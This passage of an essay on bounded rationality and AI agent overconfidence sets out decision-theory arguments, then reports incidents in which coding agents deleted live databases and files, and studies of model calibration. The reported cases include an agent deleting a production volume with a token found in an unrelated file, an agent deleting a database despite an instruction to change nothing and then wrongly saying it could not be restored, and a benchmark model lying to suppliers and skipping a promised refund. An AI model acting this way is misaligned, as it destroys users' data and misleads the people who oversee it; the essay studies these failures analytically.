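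The formula applies to anything that uses resources to think, including the photographer's agent. With the values used earlier, deleting copies is worth 1, deleting originals −100, and leaving the folder alone 0. Suppose the agent can check for certain whether the folder holds copies or originals, but checking uses resources worth 0.2. If the agent is 95% sure that the folder holds copies, its best option without checking is to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. Checking is worth 0.95 on average before subtracting the 0.2, and 0.75 after, so the agent should check. If it is 99.9% sure, deleting immediately is worth 0.899 on average, and certainty would raise that to only 0.999. This gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.2 that checking uses, so the agent should delete without checking.

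Both answers are right if the agent's probabilities are right. An agent that is 99.9% sure when it should be 95% sure will delete without checking and lose 4.05 on average, when it would have gained 0.75 by checking. Its overconfidence makes the deletion look safe and also makes the check look like a waste of time. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents are overconfident in this way.

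Any theory in which minds weigh the time and effort thinking takes faces an obvious objection. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) point out that calculating the best time to stop searching can require knowing all the options and consequences that the search was supposed to discover. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely do this calculation, because evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly done it for them and left them with simple rules. For an AI agent, training would have to produce these rules. Because such rules fit the situations that shaped them, Lieder and Griffiths define a weaker standard, under which a strategy only has to be the best one given limited information about the environment.

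### One good reason

The shortcuts discussed so far save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that shortcuts can also be more accurate than methods that use all the available information, even when gathering information and thinking take no effort. They study *ecological rationality*, meaning how a strategy's success or failure depends on its environment.

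Their main example is a rule called *take-the-best*, for judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two German cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a *validity*, which is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer at all. If the city with a team is the larger one in 87 out of 100 pairs where only one city has a team, the cue's validity is 0.87. The rule has three steps:

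1. Look through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Conclude that the city with that cue is larger.

Suppose the cues in order are being the capital, hosting trade fairs, having a top-league team, and having a university. Neither city is the capital and both host trade fairs, so the rule moves on to the third cue. Only the first city has a team, so the rule picks it and stops, without checking whether either city has a university. Only the second city has one, but even twenty further cues in its favour wouldn't change the answer.

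The obvious alternative is *multiple regression*, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison of four strategies on 20 real data sets, with an average of 7.7 cues each. The strategies learned from part of the data and then made predictions about the rest.

| Strategy | Cues looked up | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
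|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| First cue that differs, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original data best, but take-the-best made better predictions using only a third of the cues. Gigerenzer's team had expected take-the-best to do slightly worse than regression. When they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that it would trail by five to ten points.

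Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Gut Feelings*, is less surprised that regression was beaten. One of the 20 contests was to predict dropout rates at 57 schools, with half of the schools used for learning. A regression with 18 variables and fewer than thirty schools to learn from is almost bound to do badly, so beating it shows little.

That criticism of the contest with regression is fair, but take-the-best has also beaten stronger methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test in which Nick Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city problem. Take-the-best kept up until the methods were trained on more than about 40% of the cities, and then fell behind. But Chater's team had scored the methods partly on cities used to train them, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton scored them only on new cities, take-the-best won at every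 sample size. Germany has a limited number of cities, however, so neither analysis tested the methods with abundant data. Collins's point may be the best clue to why the rule wins.

### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. Let *y* be a quantity to be predicted. It equals a true underlying value *f* plus some random noise ε, which averages zero and has variance σ². A prediction rule learns from a sample of past cases and predicts *g*. A different sample would have led it to a different prediction, so let *m* be its average prediction over all the samples it might have seen. The error on a new case then splits into three parts:

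*y* − *g* = (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*) + ε.

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squared terms and three cross terms. The cross terms all average to zero, because *m* − *g* averages zero by the definition of *m*, ε averages zero, and the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the sample the rule learned from. This leaves

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = (*f* − *m*)² + E[(*g* − *m*)²] + σ².

The first term is the square of the *bias*, which is how far off the rule is on average. The second is the *variance*, which is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. The last is noise, which no rule can remove.

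Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Leaving out noise, which is the same for every rule, its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible rule with a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 0.5² + 9 = 9.25. The simple rule therefore has the lower error, although the flexible rule is closer to right on average. If more data reduces the flexible rule's variance to 2, its error falls to 2.25, below the simple rule's. More data might also reduce the simple rule's variance, but its bias would keep its error at 4 or more.

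Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting temperatures on the other days. They also ran an artificial version in which they knew the true pattern. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted better than a much more complex one that could have matched it exactly.

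Take-the-best has low variance because it ignores how the cues relate to one another. The city cues do overlap, but a method that learns the overlaps from a few dozen cities will also learn some that are only coincidences. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by having the rule recalculate each cue's validity given the cues it had already checked. With that one change, its accuracy on the city problem fell to about the level of the more complex methods.

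An AI agent that has done three jobs for the photographer is in a similar position. It could develop a detailed theory of how the photographer names folders, or it could follow a crude rule such as "never permanently delete photographs". With only three jobs to learn from, the crude rule is probably the better choice, even if the theory fits all three perfectly and the rule sometimes wastes disk space.

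### Where the shortcut works

Take-the-best is safest when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. A formula might give a city 8 points for the first cue, 4 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. The last three add up to only 7, so the formula always agrees with take-the-best. If the points were 5, 4, 3 and 2, a city with only the first cue would score 5 and a rival with the second and third would score 7, but take-the-best would wrongly pick the first city.

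But a good match between a rule and its environment doesn't guarantee good predictions from limited data. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with the favourable pattern and unrelated cues, and a version of take-the-best that recalculates validities did better there than the ordinary version. The ordinary version did better in another environment, where every cue was as closely tied to the answer as possible. The rule had no bias in either environment, so the difference came from variance. How well the shortcut works therefore depends on the amount of data available to learn from as well as on the structure of the environment.

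Gigerenzer and Brighton also show how to adapt the rule by replacing one of its parts. If an agent knows little about which cues to trust, and checking another takes little effort, it can wait until two cues favor the same option before deciding. The photographer's agent was in much the same situation. It had one cue, the folder's name, and could have found a second by opening a few files.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for that agent. The contest counted every wrong answer equally, which is reasonable for city populations, because getting Bremen wrong does no serious harm. But with the photographer's values, a rule that recognised copies 71% of the time would lose an average of 28.29 per deletion. An environment includes how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a strategy can be right far more often than not and still be a very bad one.

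### Can any blunder be excused?

A defender can use these theories to make almost any error look rational by freely choosing how much effort each action is assumed to take. If the photographer's agent didn't open the files, perhaps opening them took a lot of effort. Lieder and Griffiths's method may seem to encourage this, because when people don't behave as a model predicts, the researcher can revise the assumed effort and limits and work out a new "optimal" strategy.

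Lieder and Griffiths argue that the cognitive costs a model assumes must fit the evidence about what minds can do. Once researchers have made a reasonable attempt to get these costs right, they may stop revising them, even if people still fall well short of the model. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a tool for building models, not a new standard for judging people, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

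Researchers can also use the theory to identify irrational behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. People earn points for correct answers and work at their own pace, so each extra second on one judgement leaves less time for the next. Researchers calculated how much evidence would earn the most points per second, and found that people gather more than that. Someone defending this behaviour as rational could say that people also hate being wrong, and add a penalty for errors to the model. But they should then have to measure that dislike separately, for instance by seeing what people would pay to avoid an error in some other task.

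Ecological rationality can also be accused of being unfalsifiable, since almost any habit suits some imaginable environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a similar complaint about their opponents' use of the word "representativeness". Psychologists have used it to explain both why people expect a run of reds at roulette to end and why they expect a basketball player's run of hits to continue. Since the label can explain opposite expectations, neither can count as evidence against it. Gigerenzer and Brighton propose writing each strategy as a program, so that it makes definite predictions that can fail. Researchers should likewise describe an environment before seeing whether the strategy works in it.

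Limited resources are easier to check as an excuse with AI agents, because anyone can look up how much time and money an agent spent and how much another step would have taken. Opening a few files takes very little of either, so this doesn't excuse the photographer's agent. The models that skimped on measuring blocks in Everitt and colleagues' tests are harder to judge. If their developers had trained them to finish quickly, skimping may have been the best strategy by the standard used in training, though it was a poor one for the task.

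This raises the question of whose interests count. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as part of the problem its designer has to solve. A company that pays for computing time but not for lost photographs could build an agent that is close to optimal for the company, and the photographer would still be right to call it careless.

### Who chooses the strategy?

If no strategy works everywhere, an agent has to pick the right one for each situation, and picking also takes information and effort. Reasoning carefully about which shortcut to use would cancel much of what the shortcut saves. If the agent instead uses another shortcut to choose, it still needs a way to choose that one.

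Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose one program for the whole range of environments. Any switching between methods is then part of the program, and the time it takes counts against the program's performance. This works if the designer knows the range. But an agent that people install on millions of unfamiliar laptops will run in some environments that nobody anticipated.

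Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that circumstances often narrow the choice of rule. They imagine a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 betting on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. A visitor who has heard only of Roddick can follow a simple rule and bet on the familiar name. Roddick won, and across the 2003 and 2005 tournaments this rule did at least as well as the official rankings. Someone who has heard of both players can't use the rule and needs another method. Todd and Gigerenzer add that simple rules tolerate some change in the environment, so a mind doesn't need a separate rule for every situation.

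These replies help, but they are incomplete. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that nobody is close to fully understanding how minds select their strategies. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational mind may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics", and that these will sometimes choose badly. This matters for AI agents because an agent can fail by choosing the wrong strategy, and testing each strategy separately would miss that failure. For example, an agent might be excellent at both comparing files and guessing from their names, but still guess when it should have compared.

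### Competent at what, and where?

If a strategy's success depends on the environment, then whether an agent is incompetent depends partly on where it operates. Fetching keys, which Arghal and colleagues observed even in grids with no door, would be a good habit in most games. Similarly, guessing from names may have worked well for the photographer's agent on many other laptops before it was used on one where the backup folder held the originals. A high score on ordinary laptops would have been accurate, but it would have been little help in predicting how the agent would behave on this one.

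Some incompetence does not depend on the environment. A method that is slower than an alternative and gives worse results everywhere is never the better choice. Lapses, such as deleting a folder that the agent knows contains originals, are also faults in any environment. These faults come from the agent itself, so they should worry its users wherever they run it.

When the fault does lie in the fit between the agent and its environment, though, either can be changed. A developer could make the agent open files before deleting them, or someone could set up the laptop so that deleted folders go to a recycle bin. Losing the originals would then count as, say, −1 for the trouble of restoring them, instead of −100. Deleting on a guess that is 95% likely to be right would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, so the agent's careless habit would be a reasonable way to free up space.

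## What have AI agents done when their beliefs were wrong?

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, kept two and a half years of students' homework and projects in a database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In February 2026 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a different website to AWS, and the agent deleted the database. He had nothing like a recycle bin to recover it from. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives enough detail to follow the error from start to finish.

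### Deleting the wrong copy

The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform records the services it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything in that record. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without a record of the existing services, Terraform began creating them again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it partway, then told the agent to find the new duplicates and delete only those.

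While the agent worked on this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it to compare the two sets of services. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. At some point the agent wrote that it would switch to "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been sensible with the state file the agent started with, but the replacement listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, its network and every automatic backup that Grigorev could see.

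Grigorev had read the agent's reason, thought it logical and let the command run. He discovered the deletion when he checked the course platform and found it down. Amazon's support staff found a database copy that he couldn't see, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which confused the automation about what was "real" and what it could safely delete. That mistake started the trouble, but by Grigorev's account the missing file only produced duplicates, and the loss came after he had supplied the correct one. Both he and the agent were relying on a belief that had been true earlier in the evening. Song and Cai expected an agent's record of its own actions to help it keep track of the changes it causes, but this agent lost track even though it had unpacked the archive itself.

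### Misjudging a command

Grigorev's agent was wrong about the situation, but others have been wrong about how the computer would respond to a command. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 folder links, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

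The agent had in effect assumed that every file inside the mirror was part of the mirror. The script's log counted 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 came from the old copy. The developer believes the other 48,218, about 87%, were the live project. They included the folder that held the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The deletion took 103 seconds. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Most of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' collection gave no such warning. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and the developer has since deleted the Reddit post that described it, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

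A smaller mistake in November 2025 had a similar result. On Mac and Linux computers, the symbol "~" is shorthand for the user's home folder. According to Docker, a software company, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named "~". When it tried to delete that folder, the computer treated the name as the shorthand and deleted the user's home folder instead. Docker sells tools for isolating programs, so it has a commercial reason to collect such stories, but the mechanism is standard and anyone can check it.

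In the best-known case of this kind, from July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. According to Gupta's reconstruction, each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it.

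In all three cases, the agent could have checked its belief in a second or two by listing the new folder, looking for links or printing the full path it was about to delete. None had enough evidence for its belief to justify skipping such a quick check.

### The PocketOS deletion

The most debated case of 2026 is less clear-cut. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations. On 24 April, an agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's *staging environment*, a test copy of its systems. The company's founder gave an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

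The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database.

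The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to an update from Crane that Tom's Hardware reproduced.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, that Railway gave no warning it could do more, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation or environment. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token had access to the whole account, but that Railway also offered narrower ones, including tokens limited to a single environment.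 He concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. None of the tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, so Crane seems to be right about that limitation.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site. Crane was writing before the recovery and could not have known that any recent copy had survived.

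The agent's mistake about staging explains why the damage reached PocketOS's customers, but not why the agent was deleting things. Even if its guess had been correct, it would still have deleted a test volume without being asked, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose.

The deletion also took some skill. A weaker agent would probably have got stuck at the mismatched credentials, failed to find a token, or got the request wrong. A stronger one would presumably have checked which volume it was deleting. This complicates the view that a risk model can account for flawed agents by lowering its capability setting. If an agent can do the most damage when it is able to carry out a bad plan but not to notice that the plan is bad, then lowering the setting could either raise or reduce the harm the model predicts. One case can't show at what level of capability harm peaks, or whether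 most tasks have such a peak.

Railway has since changed its system so that deletions requested by a program can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made by hand already could be.

### When nobody knows what the agent believed

Other losses are well documented, but their cause is unclear. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), a Polish report, gives the text of the message. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* adds a later apology in which the agent blamed its own "carelessness", but this doesn't explain much about the error. The agent may have mistaken the files for temporary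 copies, or it may have known what they were and written the wrong path.

In the closest real match to the photographer's case, the investor Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. According to Docker, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. This case, too, doesn't establish that the agent acted on a false belief, because a lapse or a disregarded instruction would also explain the deletion.

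In October 2026 the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television contest, lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast, but it isn't clear that an AI agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. Nobody has reported what the agent's job was, so even if it deleted the season, we don't know what goal it was pursuing.

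Users describe many similar losses on companies' own forums, though these reports are hard to verify. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* describes an agent whose visible reasoning went from the thought that a build folder "may not have been fully cleared" to a series of sweeping delete commands. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports a loss of about 240 gigabytes to OpenAI's Codex, and *CRITICAL BUG* alleges that Google's Antigravity wiped a whole drive. If these posts are accurate, the problem affects more than one company's agents. Thinking about the danger also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a test of protections against deletion deleted the developer's files.

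### Can an agent explain its own mistake?

Crane calls the agent's message a confession and treats it as testimony. In it, the agent lists the principles it had violated and admits that it had guessed. But a language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by continuing the conversation so far. It can review the commands it ran, but it may have no record of why it chose them. If the conversation includes an angry customer and a missing database, a contrite explanation is a likely continuation whether or not it is correct.

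Agents have also been wrong about simpler things than their own motives. Baude's agent told him that the files could not be restored, but he got them back through Dropbox. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, while under his instruction to change nothing. It then told him that the database could not be rolled back, but he tried anyway and it worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent said about the deletion and found out that it was wrong.

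In the PocketOS confession, the agent says it broke a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. But the rule, as the agent quotes it, is about commands in git, a program for tracking versions of files. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, although it certainly broke the spirit of the rule. Other parts of the confession are more useful because someone could check them. For instance, the session log should record whether the agent read Railway's documentation before it acted.

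The cases therefore differ widely in how well they support a diagnosis of false belief. The script, the links and the log are enough to explain the loss of the 48,218 files without the agent's own account. Grigorev's agent stated its reason before it ran the command, and the state file shows why the reason was bad. The PocketOS diagnosis depends mostly on what the agent wrote afterwards, and Baude's case offers no diagnosis.

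### How many runs went fine?

Even if every account of these cases were perfect, they wouldn't show how common such cases are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has an interest in a large number. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports about files alone. The two collections may well overlap, so adding them together could count some cases twice. Widely reported cases also generate several reports each, which is why the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page groups the coverage of the PocketOS deletion under one incident.

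Nobody knows how many times agents did similar work without incident, so the count of reports can't be turned into an accident rate. If the 290 reports cover every accident, a million jobs with access to people's files would mean one accident in about 3,400 jobs, and a billion jobs would mean one in about 3.4 million. If only one accident in a hundred is publicly reported, those rates rise to about one in 34 and one in 34,000. The reports therefore can't establish whether agents are too dangerous for anyone to use or probably more careful than the people who use them.

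The reports are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. People notice an empty folder, but a wrong figure that an agent has copied into a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for years. People with large followings are more likely to get press coverage when they lose something. Most of the cases here involve Claude, which could mean that Claude makes more mistakes, that more people give it this kind of work, or that its users complain in public more often.

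A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that such accidents happen. Estimating how often agents go wrong requires an experiment in which someone also counts the successes.

### A vending machine and the FBI

One such experiment is *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Its score is the value of its cash and unsold stock at the end. None of these jobs is hard by itself, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over months of simulated time.

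Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person who tried the task for five hours made $844. But results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it would have had if it had bought nothing and stopped after eleven days.

In its shortest run, Claude took a delivery's due date to mean that the goods had arrived. It tried to stock the machine with them and failed because they were still on their way. It then concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the daily fee continued. Claude believed the business was closed, so it took the fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Its suspicion of the fee was fairly reasonable given that belief.

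The Claude run went wrong because later steps built on a misreading instead of correcting it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales collapsed, which suggests that the models did not fail because they forgot what they were doing.

Models have since become much better at this. Andon Labs replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and also starts with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it. The rules changed between versions, so the dollar figures aren't directly comparable, but Opus 4.6 doesn't lose its business over a late delivery, as an earlier model did. Its greater competence removed that problem but made another more visible. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

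### Predicting what a script will do

An agent could avoid some accidents by predicting what a command will do before running it. Developers have built separate world models for this purpose, which read a script and predict what the computer would display. A correct prediction could have alerted the developer's agent to the folder links. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short scripts in *False Prophets*. They ran each script on a real system and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the output exactly.

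| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Code that looks like something it isn't | 91% | 31% |
| Misleading instructions in the text | 96% | 55% |
| Long computations | 48% | 31% |
| Results that depend on chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar versions of commands | 41% | 9% |
| Facts outside the script | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
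| All 700 scripts | 48% | 23% |

The paper's headline failure rate of up to 95% comes from Qwen-AgentWorld's 5%. It reflects something close to the worst case rather than ordinary use, because Imgrund and colleagues designed the scripts to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Some of the scripts request values such as the current time, which no model could predict exactly except by luck. The two models are also fairly small and specialised, and a leading agent's own predictions may be more accurate.

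Besides each script's output, the models had to predict its *exit code*, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld was much less accurate when scripts failed. It predicted the exit code correctly for 97% of the 612 scripts that finished cleanly, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory and 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. (The last figure is rough because the sample is so small.) Its overall score was 91%, but a model that predicted success every time would have scored 87%. The Code World Model scored 77%, which is below that baseline.

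Both models' time estimates were similarly optimistic. When Imgrund and colleagues reran the long computations with a one-hour limit, the models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. The Code World Model predicted that 90% of these computations would finish in under a second, but 21% were still running after an hour.

One script checked the state of a network connection called "eth0", a common name on Linux computers. The test computer had no such connection, but both models predicted that it was up. Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning referred to what a "typical" system would have. The photographer's agent made the same kind of mistake about what a backup folder would typically hold. If it had used a world model like Qwen-AgentWorld to check whether the folder was safe to delete, the model would probably have made the same assumption, and the agent would have become more confident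 for no good reason.

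## Do AI agents know when to decline, stop or ask?

Overconfidence does harm when it leads an agent to attempt something it should have left alone. How sure the agent should be before acting depends on what could be gained or lost.

### When is a task worth attempting?

Suppose success gains *G*, failure loses *L*, and declining is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero when

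*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent should attempt any task it is more likely than not to complete. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, it needs at least a 90% chance of success. In the example of the photographer's folder, where deleting copies gains 1 and deleting originals loses 100, it needs just over 99%.

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 95% expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so it goes ahead. If its true chance is 70%, it gets 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2.0 on average. With *L* = 1, the same overconfidence would be harmless, because 95% and 70% are both above the 50% threshold. Overconfidence leads to a wrong attempt only when the threshold lies between the agent's estimate and its true chance. That happens most easily when the loss from failure is large.

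Often the agent can also ask someone. Suppose that person knows whether the attempt would work, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by *k*. The agent then goes ahead only when the answer is yes, so asking is worth *pG* − *k*. Asking is better than attempting without asking when (1 − *p*)*L* > *k*, and better than declining when *pG* > *k*. With *G* = 1, *L* = 9 and *k* = 0.1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of success is between 10% and about 98.9%. The agent that believes its chance is 95% should therefore ask, because by its own estimate asking is worth 0.85 and attempting without asking is worth 0.5.

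### Nine contracts

Following these rules requires a good estimate of *p*. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models have one. In its first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks in one attempt, and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that a failure could be a very serious mistake. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

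Most of the models could predict, somewhat better than chance, which tasks they would solve. This skill, called *discrimination*, is different from calibration. If an agent can do five of ten tasks and gives itself a 50% chance on each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose which five to accept. If it instead gives itself a 99% chance on the five it can do and 90% on the others, it ranks them perfectly, but it will still accept all ten if its rule is to accept any task with at least a 50% chance of success.

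In the second experiment, bad estimates lost the models imaginary money. Barkan and colleagues offered each model sequences of nine programming contracts, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, though they adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. The sequences covered all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all the contracts would lose money if accepted. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew which tasks it could solve would average $4.50 per sequence. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and after each contract it accepted, it learned whether its code had worked.

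GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions as it failed more contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the right share. Its profits rose, but it had become more cautious about contracts in general and was no better at telling which ones it could do. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even though it failed half the time and had been told to treat each failure as a sign of overconfidence.

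A model could lose money here by overestimating its chance of success or by choosing badly given its own estimate. The second error is the belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues measured in their grid. Barkan and colleagues could distinguish the two errors because they recorded each estimate together with the decision. Accepting is sensible for a model that estimates its chance at 80%, even if the true chance is 50%, but not for one that estimates it at 20%.

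The models mostly had the first fault. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence cut-off that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions, and they also show how heavily each model weighted losses against gains. For example, a model that accepts only above 70% is acting as if *L*/(*G* + *L*) = 0.7, which means it gives losing a dollar 2.3 times as much weight as gaining one. Every model's decisions were roughly consistent with preferring more money to less and avoiding risk, so they were approximately rational given what the model believed.

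The models still didn't quite maximise profit, as Barkan and colleagues had told them to. That requires a cut-off of 50%, not 70%. Their risk aversion partly offset their overconfidence, which is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accept the right number of contracts while still overrating its chances. The models also had to write their estimate immediately before deciding. This may itself have kept their choices in line with their estimates, since Okcu and colleagues' model acted more sensibly after reasoning first. An agent tidying a disk usually doesn't have to state a percentage before each command.

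In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 real software problems and could use a tool up to 70 times on each. After every use, Barkan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model got to know the problem. These models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve, but they also gained it, more slowly, on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than those that didn't.

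The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The experiments also had no human comparison, and many software engineers are too optimistic about when they will finish their work.

### Judging finished work

An agent might judge its chances of success better once it has some work to examine. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent wrote each fix, and other agents running the same model estimated the chance that it would be correct. They gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after it was finished. The estimating agents could read the code but couldn't run it.

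| Model | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

If a correct fix counted as +1 and a wrong fix as −1, an agent with Gemini's final estimate of its success rate would expect to average +0.54 per task, but at the true success rate it would average −0.56.

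Confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks that ended well as on those that didn't, so the drop may not mean that the agents had noticed trouble. Gemini did get better at ranking the tasks as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident, but its confidence rose again once it saw a finished fix. The Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment instead grew more confident as they worked. The tasks and models differed, and Barkan's agents were judging their own work in progress, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

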